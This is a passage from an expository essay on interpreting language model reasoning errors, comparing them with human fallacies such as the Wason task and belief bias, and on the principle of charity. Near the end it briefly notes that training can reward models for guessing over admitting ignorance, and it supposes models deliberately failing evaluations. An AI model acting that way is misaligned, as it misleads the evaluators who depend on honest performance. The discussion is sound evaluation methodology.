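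### Why 9.8 came out smaller than 9.11

An error can also come from an association that has nothing to do with the question. In 2024 the research lab Transluce examined why Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, answered that 9.8 is less than 9.11. Neurons associated with the September 11 attacks and with Bible verses were active during the comparison. Verse 9:8 comes before 9:11 in a Bible chapter. When Transluce suppressed such neurons, the model gave the right answer.

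*Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the similar claim that 9.11 is greater than 9.9 to the way the numbers are split into tokens. The model often receives 9.11 as "9", "." and "11", and 9.9 as "9", "." and "9", and then compares the final pieces. Both explanations may be partly right, since the split supplies an 11 to compare and the associations could encourage the model to treat that 11 as a whole number. But the split alone gives no reason to expect that suppressing neurons for Bible verses would help.

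As with vision encoders, a failed probe would not show that the information was missing. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) reports that comparing probes' estimates of each number's size was no better than guessing when the numbers were within about 15% of each other, and 9.8 and 9.11 differ by less than 8%. Probes trained to predict directly which number was larger generally did better.

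### Four conditions for a belief

Suppose a researcher has found an internal representation that seems to mark statements as true or false. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four conditions for treating it as belief, each of which it can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- *Accuracy*: it is mostly right on subjects where the model should have true beliefs. This condition is related to the principle of charity.
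- *Coherence*: it gives consistent results when a statement is reworded, negated or combined with others.
- *Uniformity*: the same method of reading it works across subjects, from cities to numbers.
- *Use*: the model relies on it to produce its output, so altering it changes the output in the way that a change of belief would.

High accuracy alone does not show that a probe detects truth, because many other properties coincide with truth in a set of familiar facts. The probe may have learned to detect whether a statement is widely believed or easy to check online. Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier tested published probes that were over 80% accurate on simple statements such as "Paris is the capital of France". When they added negated statements to a set of common facts, accuracy fell to between 40 and 60%, even after the probes were trained further on other negated sentences. This suggests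 that the probes had not found a general representation of truth.

The conditions can be applied to one of Qwen2.5-32B's errors, its rejection of valid arguments such as the one concluding that some dogs are cats. The candidate belief is that the argument is invalid, and the candidate representation is the validity vector.

| Condition | Evidence | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The vector reflects the model's own verdicts, which are nearly always right when truth and validity agree but only 61 to 68% right when they conflict | Partly |
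| Coherence | Three wordings of the instructions gave similar content effects, but nobody checked whether the same argument got the same verdict when its premises changed places | Unclear |
| Uniformity | The arguments all have one basic structure and use only ten sets of terms | Unclear |
| Use | Steering with the vector reverses nearly all verdicts | Yes, for one-word answers |

This is not enough to establish a false belief that the argument is invalid. The behaviour is evidence against such a belief, since written reasoning cut the share of these arguments that the model rejected from 39% to 7%. The model can usually work out that they are valid but often fails to when it must answer in one word. That requirement is an auxiliary demand, and when the model has no room to reason, it seems to rely on the falsity of the conclusion instead.

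### Why internal findings still need behaviour

In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) object that a representation could meet all four conditions without being a belief. It might instead be what philosophers call acceptance, which means treating something as true for a practical purpose. A defence lawyer, for example, can accept in court that her client is innocent without believing it. Acceptance guides action and has to be fairly coherent, so researchers using a probe could easily mistake it for belief. To tell the two apart, they have to change the situation, because belief should respond to evidence but not to a change in the stakes alone, while acceptance can respond to the stakes.

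They also point out that beliefs may be fragmented, so that different situations bring out different ones. A probe trained on a single task would miss this.

Herrmann and Levinstein look inside models partly because they think models' behaviour provides little evidence. In 2024 they wrote that models do not engage in long-term planning, but some models now carry out long software projects as agents, which gives researchers much more behaviour to interpret. Their other reason is that researchers can alter a model's internal state precisely and rerun it from the same starting point, which they cannot do with a person. This reason still holds for models whose weights are public.

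Friedman and Duede's objection is stronger against probes than against steering, because steering experiments already measure what the model does. However, most of the steering experiments described here measured only a one-word answer. A researcher could steer Qwen2.5-32B towards "valid" on an invalid argument, then ask it for a counterexample or have it use the conclusion in a further argument. If the model still produces a good counterexample, the vector controls little more than the choice of word. The vector acts much more like a belief if the model stops finding counterexamples and builds on the conclusion.

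## Comparing the mistake with human mistakes

Qwen2.5-32B often rejected valid arguments because their conclusions were false, and people do the same. The evaluator should next check whether people make the mistake under investigation, and on the same questions. If many people give the same wrong answer, the question may be misleading, or the model may have picked up a human habit from its training text. If nobody does, the evaluator should look harder at causes that affect only models, such as tokenization.

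### Wason's selection task

The psychologist Peter Wason devised the best-known reasoning puzzle of this kind in the 1960s. Four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The experimenter claims that any card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other, and asks people which cards they must turn over to check this.

The answer is A and 7. An odd number behind the A or a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. Nothing behind the K or the 4 could break it, because the rule doesn't apply to consonants. In general, only a case of p without q can show that "if p then q" is false.

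*Tversky and Kahneman's Cognitive Illusions* (Bruckmaier, Krauss and colleagues, 2021) reports that only 5 of the first 128 students solved Wason's card puzzle. Most chose either A and 4 (46%) or A alone (33%). When Wason had students turn over the 7 and they found an A behind it, they still said that they hadn't needed to choose the 7. *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024) cites a study in which even academic mathematicians solved the abstract puzzle less than half the time.

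People do much better with some familiar rules. In one version, the cards represent customers in a bar, and the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21. The cards show beer, soda, 25 and 16. Many more people choose correctly (beer and 16), although the logical form is the same. Some psychologists think that people have specialised abilities for reasoning about social rules. A simpler difference is that a drinking law stays in force when somebody breaks it, so the task is to find offenders, whereas Wason's students had to find out whether a rule was true. The improvement is also unreliable. Lampinen and colleagues cite several studies that found poor results even with plausible everyday rules.

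Wason attributed the usual error to confirmation bias, a tendency to look for cases that fit the rule. Later psychologists preferred matching bias, a tendency to pick whatever the rule mentions. A rule containing "not" can distinguish these explanations. If the rule is that cards with a vowel do *not* have an even number on the other side, the right cards are A and 4, which matching bias also predicts, whereas confirmation bias predicts A and 7. Abe, Ozeki and colleagues (2026) explain in *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models* that people tend to keep choosing the cards the rule mentions, so they get this version right.

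Matching is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In *The Roles of Rule Type and Word Term in the Deductive Reasoning of Adults with and without Dyslexia*, participants did worse on "if p then q" than on all three forms with a negation, including "if not p then q", for which matching leads to two wrong cards.

### Belief bias

Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. The table shows how often people called four arguments valid in a 1983 experiment by Evans and colleagues, as reported in *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (Trippas, Kellen and colleagues, 2018).

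| Argument | Example | Called valid |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable | No cigarettes are inexpensive; some addictive things are inexpensive; so some addictive things are not cigarettes | 92% |
| Valid, unbelievable | No addictive things are inexpensive; some cigarettes are inexpensive; so some cigarettes are not addictive | 46% |
| Invalid, believable | No addictive things are inexpensive; some cigarettes are inexpensive; so some addictive things are not cigarettes | 92% |
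| Invalid, unbelievable | No cigarettes are inexpensive; some addictive things are inexpensive; so some cigarettes are not addictive | 8% |

The human results give a content effect of ((92 − 46) + (92 − 8))/2 = 65 points, using the same formula that gave 35 points for Qwen2.5-32B's immediate answers. The comparison is rough because the arguments were different, but it gives no reason to think the model's bias is unusually strong.

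In this experiment, people could not tell valid from invalid arguments at all when the conclusion was believable, but this is not the general rule. Trippas and colleagues reanalysed 22 studies with 993 participants and found that, overall, a believable conclusion makes people more willing to answer "valid" without changing how well they tell the two kinds of argument apart. An evaluator should therefore count wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected arguments separately, because two reasoners with the same ability can make quite different errors if one is more willing to answer "valid".

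### Giving people and models the same test

A difference in scores means little if people and models took different tests, as the psychologist Chaz Firestone pointed out in 2020. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) summarises his point that the way experimenters give a task to people and to machines can hide what either can do. According to *Just aware enough* (2026), Firestone wanted "species-fair" comparisons that allow for the particular constraints on machines.

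Millière and Rathkopf give an example in which an unfair comparison changed the result. One team had found that people beat language models at matching verbs to their subjects across nested clauses. The people had received instructions, training and feedback, but the models had received only the sentences. When Lampinen put a few worked examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better, even on sentences more deeply nested than those the people had seen.

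Time limits can distort a comparison in the same way. *More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) found that 34 of 45 vision models named objects from their silhouettes more accurately than people did. But the human answers came from an older experiment, described in *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020), in which people saw each picture for only a fifth of a second.

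Changing the answer format to suit both people and models also has drawbacks. Lampinen and colleagues made both choose exactly two of Wason's cards. This rules out "A alone", which a third of Wason's students had chosen, and it gives a random guess a one in six chance of being right, which is higher than the success rate of Wason's students.

The human score also depends on who took part and why. *H-ARC* (2024), a study of people solving a set of abstract puzzles, warns that its averages describe what internet workers do at a given rate of pay. Higher rewards for correct answers, tighter time limits or a broader sample might have changed those averages.

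Some researchers ignore human error altogether. Millière and Rathkopf call it anthropocentric bias to judge models by human standards without a good reason. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) discusses the related mistake of judging nonhuman performance against an inflated idea of human competence, which the philosopher Cameron Buckner named "anthropofabulation." Researchers make this mistake when they excuse people's errors as lapses but demand near-perfect scores from models. More than nine in ten of Wason's students failed his original puzzle, so a standard that required solving it would imply that those students couldn't reason.

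### Measuring whether two reasoners make the same errors

Even a fair comparison of accuracy does not show whether people and models fail on the same questions. Geirhos and colleagues measure this with *error consistency*, which is Cohen's kappa applied to whether each answer is right or wrong. Let p₁ and p₂ be the accuracies of two reasoners on the same questions. If their errors are independent, the share of questions that they both get right or both get wrong should be about

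c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

With c_obs for the share actually observed, error consistency is

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

Suppose a person and three models each answer 80 of the same 100 questions correctly. Then c_exp = 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68 for every pair, but κ can vary widely.

| Model | Errors it shares with the person | c_obs | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 of 20 | 0.90 | 0.69 |
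| B | 4 of 20 | 0.68 | 0 |
| C | 0 of 20 | 0.60 | −0.25 |

The difference matters if the person checks the model's work. Suppose the questions have two options and she checks each answer by solving the question herself. She will miss 15 of model A's errors and none of model C's, although the models are equally accurate.

When a question has more than two possible answers, κ leaves out half of the error profile because it ignores which wrong answer each reasoner gave. A model that chose K and 4 on Wason's task would count as agreeing with a student who chose A and 4. An evaluator should also compare the wrong answers.

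A more serious problem is that κ has a ceiling when one reasoner is much more accurate than the other, as Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) show in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*. If people are right on 71% of questions and a model is right on 90%, they must disagree on at least 19% of the questions, even if people miss every question the model misses. With these accuracies c_exp is 0.668, so κ cannot exceed (0.81 − 0.668)/0.332 = 0.43. The model would look only moderately human even if people made all the same errors it did. Klein and colleagues recommend choosing questions that people get right about half the time, which removes this distortion.

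The estimates are also imprecise. Klein and colleagues found that even with 400 questions, the 95% confidence interval for κ is about 0.2 wide. They conclude that the gap between people and vision models is probably real, but that many published differences between models could be due to chance.

Athreya and Malladi used only 80 silhouettes, so the exact ranking of the models means little. Of the 34 models that were more accurate than people, 30 had lower error consistency with people than people had with one another, typically about 78% of the human level. The other four, led by Claude Opus 4.6, matched or slightly exceeded the human level. A model can therefore be more accurate than people and still have trouble with the same pictures that people do.

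### The selection task in language models

Lampinen and colleagues wrote new versions of Wason's task and gave them to people and to older models such as GPT-3.5. Both did better with realistic rules than with arbitrary ones. But the larger models were generally more accurate than people, and people's errors followed a different pattern.

Abe and colleagues repeated the comparison of rules on nine newer open-weight models. They wrote 80 problems with arbitrary rules about things like letters and numbers, and 80 with rules about what someone must or must not do, for example, that a nurse must wear gloves if blood is spilled. An answer counted as correct only if the model selected exactly the right cards. These are some of the results from prompts without worked examples.

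| Model | Rules about what one must do | Arbitrary rules |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100.0% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 98.8% | 60.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77.5% | 38.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67.5% | 40.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 62.5% | 52.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 17.5% | 12.5% |

Every model did better on the first kind of rule with every prompt, by between 5.0 and 41.2 percentage points. Abe and colleagues take this as a sign that models, like people, reason better about obligations. But the nurse's rule also makes sense, while the arbitrary rules connect unrelated things, so the advantage could come from familiar content rather than from obligation. Adding sensible rules that only state facts, such as that a wet road is slippery, would help separate the two explanations.

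The negated rules produced some clear cases of matching. With rules about what one must do, Llama 3.3 70B always selected the card showing that the second half of the rule was false when the rule mentioned what was on that card, but only 47.5% of the time when it did not, although the card was just as necessary. It selected the card showing that the second half was true, which nobody needs to turn over, 62.5% of the time when the rule mentioned what was on it and never otherwise.

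Matching bias describes the weaker models in this study much better than the strongest ones, GPT-OSS-120B and the two Qwen3 models. These three made almost no errors with rules about what one must do, so there was little for matching bias to explain. They made more errors with arbitrary rules, but they chose the unnecessary cards more often when the rule did *not* mention them. GPT-OSS-120B chose the unnecessary second card 25% of the time when the rule did not mention it and 5% of the time when it did.

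### Everyday reasoning

In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan compared people and models on ordinary situations instead of logic puzzles. They wrote 433 two-option questions. In one, Chicago is north of Ali, Ali turns around, and the question is whether Chicago is now north or south of Ali. They tested 46 models and 142 people, who each answered 55 questions.

People were right only 71% of the time, and irrelevant details affected their accuracy. They scored 64% on compass questions about distant places such as cities and 58% on those about nearby objects such as paintings, even though turning around doesn't change the compass direction of either. The models had trouble with much the same types of question. Gemma 4 12B, whose results best matched people's, was right 61% of the time, and its results correlated with theirs at 0.89 across question types. The resemblance was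 weaker within a single type.

People's errors were more than slips. When Studdiford and Lupyan retested a second group, getting a question wrong the first time nearly quadrupled the odds of getting it wrong again, and people defended their wrong answers in writing. But the retest is poorly documented. The paper gives the group's size as 49 in one place and 70 in another. It also describes repeating only the questions people had got wrong, but estimating those odds requires repeating some they had got right.

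Some of the "errors" may also be reasonable readings. In one question, a stew is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the stew gets either warmer or colder. Fewer than 1% of people chose "colder", the answer in the key. A listener who assumes that the stove is relevant, as Grice would expect, will suppose Ali is heating the stew. When coffee replaced the stew, 79% chose "colder", perhaps because people don't usually heat coffee on a stove. When nearly everyone gives the same wrong answer, the evaluator should re-examine the question before concluding that people and models reason badly in the same way.

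The strongest models departed from the human pattern. DeepSeek-R1 was right 90% of the time and GPT-5.2 was right 87% of the time, and their answers were worse predictors of which questions people would find hard. Studdiford and Lupyan attribute this to the models avoiding mistakes that people often make.

### Do stronger models make more human errors?

Richardson, Kearns and colleagues (2025) seem to have found the opposite in *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning*. They used a theory that people keep several possibilities in mind and, when new information arrives, too quickly drop those that seem not to fit.

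Suppose that either Mary has an ace and another player has a king, or John has a queen and another player has a jack. Suppose also that Sally has a king. It doesn't follow that Mary has an ace, because the second possibility could be true and Sally could still have a king. In earlier experiments, 60% of people said that it did follow. According to the theory, the word "king" draws people's attention to the first possibility, and they forget the second.

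Richardson and colleagues had a program generate 383 problems for which the theory predicts a fallacy, and gave them to 38 models. For each model, they calculated the share of wrong answers that matched the predicted fallacy. This share tended to be higher (a rank correlation of 0.36) for models with better ratings on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two responses. Accuracy, which averaged 40.6%, had no relation to the ratings.

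Richardson and colleagues looked for further evidence of a human pattern by reversing the order of the premises, which is known to affect people's answers. For one version of GPT-4o, 46% of the fallacies then became correct answers, though some might also have disappeared if the same problems had been rerun unchanged. They tested no people on these problems, so "human-like" here means that an answer agrees with a theory about people.

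The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they measure different things. Richardson and colleagues counted how many of a model's wrong answers were humanlike. Studdiford and Lupyan measured how well a model's results on all the questions predicted people's results. As a model improves, it can become more humanlike on the first measure and less humanlike on the second. In the following invented example, people get 29 of 100 questions wrong.

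| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 40 | 10 |
| Of these, on questions that people also get wrong | 20 | 8 |
| Share of errors in common with people | 50% | 80% |
| κ with people | 0.37 | 0.31 |

The stronger model no longer makes most of the errors peculiar to models, so its remaining errors are mainly ones that people make. But it also correctly answers many questions that people get wrong, which lowers κ.

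This cannot be the full explanation, because the better-rated models in Richardson and colleagues' study did not make fewer errors on the 383 problems. The studies also used different kinds of question, and Richardson and colleagues' models date from early 2025 or before. A better test would give the same questions to the same models and to people, and report both measures. Until someone does this, we can't safely make a general claim about whether stronger models err more or less like people.

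### When people and models share an error

A model and a person can make the same mistake without that proving it has the same cause. Geirhos and colleagues point out that Quicksort and Mergesort, two methods of sorting a list, always produce the same output by different steps. They consider similar errors necessary, but not sufficient, for concluding that two systems use the same strategy. Models also learn from human writing, which contains human fallacies. Richardson and colleagues mention this as a possible explanation for their results, along with later training that rewards responses people like. A model could therefore reproduce the usual answer to a puzzle without the process that led people to it.

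Faults in the test can also make a person and a model appear to share errors. Suppose each gets 5 of 95 sound questions wrong, with no overlap, so that κ is close to zero. Then suppose the test has five more questions whose answer key is wrong. Both answer these correctly, but the grader marks them wrong. Each then has ten recorded errors in 100, five of them in common, and κ rises to (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.44. Comparing the model with people therefore can't replace checking the answer key, and an unexpectedly high κ is a reason to check the key again.

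Evidence for a common cause is stronger if the same change affects people and models in the same way, as reversing the premises may do. Studdiford and Lupyan went further and intervened inside the models. They identified some attention heads, which are components of the attention mechanism, that responded to incidental content such as "painting" or "mountain", and others that responded to relations such as "north of". Switching off the content heads reduced the models' resemblance to people more than switching off random heads did, while switching off the relation heads reduced it less than switching off random heads. This is good evidence that sensitivity to content produces the human-like answers in these models. The paper's subtitle includes the phrase "shared mechanisms", but nobody performed the corresponding experiment on people, so the claim that people use the same mechanism is an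 inference from their behaviour.

### When only the model makes the error

An error that no person would make is equally inconclusive. Someone who sees each letter of "strawberry" is unlikely to miscount the r's, but a model that receives the word as three tokens can miscount them even if it reasons well about other things.

Millière and Rathkopf discuss a harder case, in which researchers disagreed about whether models can reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues had shown that models match or beat the average person on puzzles such as "If ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" Lewis and Mitchell then scrambled the alphabet and found that the models did much worse, so they concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the new version requires counting positions in the unfamiliar alphabet, which models do badly unless they can run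 a program.

People also have to keep track of positions, but they can look back at the scrambled alphabet, so the same auxiliary demand may be much easier for them to meet. The reply would be more convincing if models that could count the positions also solved the puzzles. An evaluator can test this by numbering the letters in the prompt. If the model then succeeds, counting was probably the obstacle, but if it still fails, Lewis and Mitchell's explanation becomes more likely.

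Millière and Rathkopf also object to what they call *mechanistic chauvinism*, the assumption that a model lacks a real competence if it solves a problem differently from people. They compare a model that has memorised a huge table of sums with one that has learned a general method of addition unlike the human one. Only the second is competent at addition, because it can add numbers it has never seen together. An evaluator who finds a strange mistake in a model's arithmetic should therefore test the model on many new sums, because the results are better evidence of its competence than the strangeness of the mistake.

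## How charitable an interpreter should be

Some errors remain after all these checks, and the evaluator then has to interpret them. The same wrong answer could come from bad reasoning, good reasoning from a false belief, or an unusual use of a word. Philosophers first met this problem when thinking about translation, and argued over it again when psychologists reported that people reason badly.

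### Charity and humanity

W. V. Quine imagined a linguist translating an unknown language with only the speakers' behaviour as evidence. He thought that if a translation makes the speakers seem absurd, the linguist should usually blame the translation. Thagard and Nisbett (1983), in *Rationality and Charity*, quote his remark that a speaker's "silliness, beyond a certain point, is less likely than bad translation".

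Quine was strictest about logic. The linguist identifies the word for "not" by noticing that it turns sentences the speakers accept into sentences they reject, and the word for "and" by noticing that they accept a combined sentence when they accept both halves. If she then translates a sentence they accept as "it is raining and it is not raining", her translation conflicts with the evidence she used to identify those two words.

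Donald Davidson extended the idea from logic to beliefs in general. Ludwig, in *Rationality, Language, and the Principle of Charity*, separates two strands in Davidson's view, the first of which concerns coherence. To believe that there is a gun in the desk drawer, a person must also believe that guns fire bullets, that drawers open and have space inside, and much else. She can be wrong about this gun only if she is right about most of these things. If she thought that guns were alive and drawers were liquid, we would have no reason to say that her belief was about a gun in a drawer.

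The second strand concerns truth. Whether a speaker accepts a sentence depends on what she means by it and what she believes, and an interpreter starts out knowing neither. If the speaker accepts a sentence whenever a rabbit runs past, the interpreter can conclude that the sentence is about rabbits only by assuming that the speaker is usually right about what is in front of her.

Together these ideas make up the *principle of charity*, the rule that an interpreter should, other things equal, read a subject as mostly right and rational. David Lewis set similar constraints in a 1974 paper. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues cite it in *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) for the view that having a mind means being interpretable against a background of rationality and truth. Lewis allowed for mistakes that a subject's evidence and training would naturally produce.

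Daniel Dennett went further and made rationality part of what it is to have beliefs. His interpreter works out what a system ought to believe and want, given its senses, needs and history, and predicts that it will act accordingly. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes his claim that anything whose behaviour this method predicts well is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". Dennett accepted the awkward consequence that when people contradict themselves, there is no coherent way to describe what they believe.

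In 1973 Richard Grandy instead proposed the *principle of humanity*. Under this principle, an interpreter should attribute to the subject the beliefs, including mistaken ones, that a person in the subject's position would have.

Because its information was out of date, GPT-4o said that Geoffrey Hinton and John Hopfield had not won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. The principles of charity and humanity support different readings of this mistake. Charity favours a reading on which the model was right, for example that nothing in its training text reported such an award. Humanity favours a false belief, since anyone whose reading stopped before the announcement would think that the two men had not won. An evaluator could test this by asking for a short biography of Hinton. The model should leave out the prize without comment if it has the false belief, but warn that its information may be old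 if it meant only that it had no record of an award. Humanity gives the more natural reading here, because GPT-4o denied that they had won instead of saying that it didn't know.

The disagreement is smaller in practice, because few defenders of charity want to make as many statements as possible come out true. Rysiew (2008), in *Rationality Disputes*, takes charity to forbid only attributing *inexplicable* errors, and GPT-4o's error is easy to explain.

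### Cohen's defence of human reason

When psychologists reported that most people fail Wason's selection task and the Linda problem, some philosophers replied that no experiment could show people to be irrational. L. Jonathan Cohen gave the best-known argument in *Can human irrationality be experimentally demonstrated?* (1981). Stich (1985), in *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?*, reconstructs it roughly as follows:

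1. A theory of how people ought to reason has to rest on human intuitions about which particular inferences are good.
2. The theorist looks for the simplest set of rules that fits most of these intuitions, and disregards scattered exceptions.
3. A psychologist who wants to describe people's underlying competence starts from the same intuitions and simplifies them in the same way.
4. The two theories are therefore identical, so normal people's competence always matches the correct rules.

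On this view, people who get the selection task wrong make errors of performance, like slips of the tongue. Inattention or poor memory interferes with a faultless competence. Cohen wrote that if an experiment seemed to reveal a different competence, it would only give us a reason to revise the rules. He also pointed out that the students who fail these tests go on to run the institutions of a modern society.

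Stich's main reply to Cohen is that competence in reasoning may vary from person to person. French and English speakers have different linguistic competences, and Cohen gives little reason to think that everyone reasons with the same competence, beyond a brief suggestion that it may be innate. If people differ, Cohen's method produces several sets of rules. Linguists can accept that, since nobody needs to decide whether French or English is correct, but anyone who wants a theory of good reasoning has to decide which set of rules is correct.

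Cohen could say that each person's rules are right for that person, but then a stupid inference would be correct for anyone disposed to make it. He also can't let the majority decide which rules are right, because most people wrongly ignore regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme results to be followed by more ordinary ones. Stich suggests that we judge reasoning by the standards that experts accept after reflection. This explains why sensible people distrust their own intuitions when they learn that statisticians reject them.

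Thagard, a philosopher, and Nisbett, a psychologist, add that the rules for reasoning from evidence have improved over the past 400 years, while English grammar has not. They also cite evidence that training in statistics makes people better at everyday problems, which is hard to explain if everyone already has the competence to reason correctly.

One of their examples concerns two hospitals, one with about 15 births a day and the other with about 45. People tend to think that days when more than 60% of the babies are boys are equally common at both. If boys and girls are equally likely, this happens on about 15% of days at the small hospital but only 7% at the large one. A defender of Cohen would have to find something that stops people from using a rule about sample size that they already have, and it is simpler to suppose that many of them have never learned it.

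### Which arguments succeed

Rysiew reports a consensus that no philosophical argument clearly sets an important limit on how irrational people could turn out to be. That seems right about Cohen's argument, but a modest form of Davidson's point about coherence holds up. An experimenter who reports that a student chose the wrong cards has already assumed that the student understood the instructions, wanted to answer and knew what a card was. Ludwig concludes that such experiments cannot show people to be irrational overall. He borrows Ernest Sosa's comparison to someone who infers that people cannot see well because their eyesight falls short of some superhuman standard.

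But people who are mostly rational can still make systematic errors in one area, such as statistics, and Stich and the psychologists only need to show errors of that kind.

Davidson's claim that most beliefs must be true is less secure. Ludwig objects that it requires every possible speaker to be able to interpret every other speaker, whereas communication requires only that people with similar beliefs and languages can understand one another. Thagard and Nisbett cite Colin McGinn's objection that we can see which objects affect a speaker, and so have some idea of what her beliefs are about, without first assuming that those beliefs are true.

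Dennett's requirement that believers be fully rational fails in ordinary cases. Some students who took Wason's card selection task understood it but still insisted on the wrong cards and argued for them. As Stich says, we can coherently claim that they believed those cards were right. He thinks we can describe someone's error in terms of beliefs as long as we can imagine making it ourselves.

Dennett also appealed to natural selection, which he expected to favour methods of reasoning that usually produce true beliefs. Stich replied by citing experiments in which researchers made rats ill with radiation hours after a meal with an unfamiliar taste. The rats avoided that taste from then on. In the wild, a rat with this habit could be wrong about most of the foods it avoids and still benefit, because eating poison harms it much more than missing a meal.

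### Five strengths of charity

Charity comes in degrees, and Thagard and Nisbett distinguish five:

1. Do not assume in advance that people are irrational.
2. Do not favour that interpretation over others at the start.
3. Do not judge people irrational without an empirically justified account of what they are doing when they break the rules.
4. Judge them irrational only on overwhelming evidence.
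5. Never judge them irrational.

They defend the third rule, which requires an explanation of the error as well as proof that it occurred. They apply it even to contradictions. Hegel wrote that a moving thing is both here and not here at the same moment. A translator who followed the strictest rule would have to look for a consistent meaning. But Hegel was deliberately challenging the law of contradiction, and his interest in Zeno's paradoxes of motion explains why, so the translator should leave the contradiction in.

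The first two rules are too weak to help much, since someone who follows them can still call a person irrational on slight evidence. The last two make errors hard to discover and therefore hard to correct. They also encourage interpreters to invent a new source of interference for each mistake, until the theory that people are rational becomes more complicated than its rival.

In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, models gave full marks to badly argued solutions with correct answers. These marking errors are a good test of the five rules. Suppose an open-weight model from the study gives such a solution full marks every time an evaluator repeats and rewords the request.

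| Rule | May the evaluator conclude that the model marks irrationally? |
|---|---|
| No assumption of irrationality in advance | Yes, once she has looked at the evidence |
| No initial preference for irrationality | Yes, if this explains the marks better than the alternatives do |
| An empirically justified account | Provisionally, because the final answer seems to determine the mark |
| Overwhelming evidence | Not yet, because some marks have another explanation |
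| Never | No, so she has to find a rational explanation |

The account rests on the finding that the open-weight models often, but not always, reversed a favourable verdict when only the final answer changed. The answer therefore matters a great deal, but the models may still have detected the faults in the reasoning and marked them leniently. The evaluator can test this by deleting the final answer and asking for a new mark. A model that relied on the answer should then either detect the bad reasoning or give marks that bear little relation to the reasoning's quality. A model that was lenient should keep giving high marks to bad solutions.

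The task was to mark the reasoning, and a teacher who relied on the model would need to know that it had not done so. This is true even though someone who follows the strictest rule could reasonably say that a marker can trust correct answers, because they usually come from sound reasoning.

Of the five, Thagard and Nisbett's own rule suits evaluators best. It lets them report a real defect but not infer one from failure alone. When nobody can say what a model is doing instead, the evaluator should report an unexplained error and its frequency, and leave open whether the model lacks the competence.

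### What is different about a model

Cohen's argument would not apply to models even if it worked for people. If the rules of logic and probability rest on anyone's intuitions, they rest on human ones. A model that always thought a longer statement more probable than a shorter one would give us no reason to revise the conjunction rule.

Stich emphasised that natural selection need not favour true beliefs, and the same holds for training, which favours whatever earns the reward. When answers are marked only right or wrong, a model does better by guessing than by admitting ignorance, just as a rat does better by avoiding too many foods than too few. An evaluator therefore can't assume that training has made a model's beliefs mostly true, or its methods sound, outside the tasks where developers checked its answers.

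Developers train language models to predict human writing and then, usually, to give responses that people rate highly. Both stages reward explanations that sound sensible. If a person defends a choice of cards with a clear argument, that is fairly good evidence that she believes the argument. A similar argument from a model is weaker evidence, because the model might produce it whether or not it had guided the choice. Charity should therefore depend less on how reasonable a model sounds and more on whether it solves new problems and acts consistently with its answers.

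Grzankowski and colleagues reject the argument that models merely predict the next word and so never reason. They say that an explanation in terms of training makes a mental explanation unnecessary only if the two compete and the training explanation is better, and often they do not compete. Predicting the last word of "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is ..." takes some logic, and a model may learn to reason because reasoning improves its predictions. They accept that the two explanations do compete when a model reports conscious experiences, since its training text is full of such reports. It seems right to be just as cautious about a model's explanations of its own mistakes, because people write a great deal about theirs.

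The principle of humanity is harder to apply to a model than to a person. A model's evidence is mostly text, which explains why it repeats common misconceptions and misses recent events. But no person has read so much and seen so little, or received words as tokens, so it is hard to imagine what a person would believe in that position. Stich's test has the same difficulty, because if we can describe only errors that we can imagine making, we may be unable to describe what a model believes when it miscounts the letters in a short word. Thagard and Nisbett's rule requires only a well-supported account of the error, which may be quite unlike any account of a human mistake.

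Such accounts can be easier to test on models than on people, because psychologists can't switch off a habit they suspect of misleading a student. When researchers suppressed the neurons for Bible verses in Llama 3.1 8B, the model corrected its comparison of 9.8 and 9.11. If a model's weights and training data are public, an evaluator has less excuse for guessing what it did. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) recommends this kind of work instead of treating whether models understand as a yes-or-no question.

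Internal evidence plays a limited role for an interpretationist. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, explain that interpretationism requires only the right patterns in a system's behaviour as a whole, not a particular internal state for each belief. They apply the view to cases in which a model makes up a new name for something. A system with beliefs and intentions could do this, but a library could not, because it only passes on what people have written. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, consider both internal representations and dispositions to act. An evaluator can look inside a model to find which shortcut produced an error, and can observe more of its behaviour to find how far the shortcut extends.

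Too much charity can also make a model look dishonest. Thagard and Nisbett warn that if we assume other people are fully rational, we will blame their harmful actions on selfishness or malice when they have made a mistake. An evaluator who assumes that a model is fully competent may likewise conclude that it failed on purpose. Models might fail on purpose, but an evaluator needs separate evidence to show it, such as failures that occur only when the model has something to gain from a low score.

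### From a failure to a missing ability

Grzankowski and colleagues examine a common argument against crediting models with abilities. According to this argument, a model with a certain ability would succeed at every task for which that ability is enough, so a failure at one of these tasks should make us less confident that the model has it. They agree that failures can lower our confidence, but only if there is no equally good explanation on which the model still has the ability.

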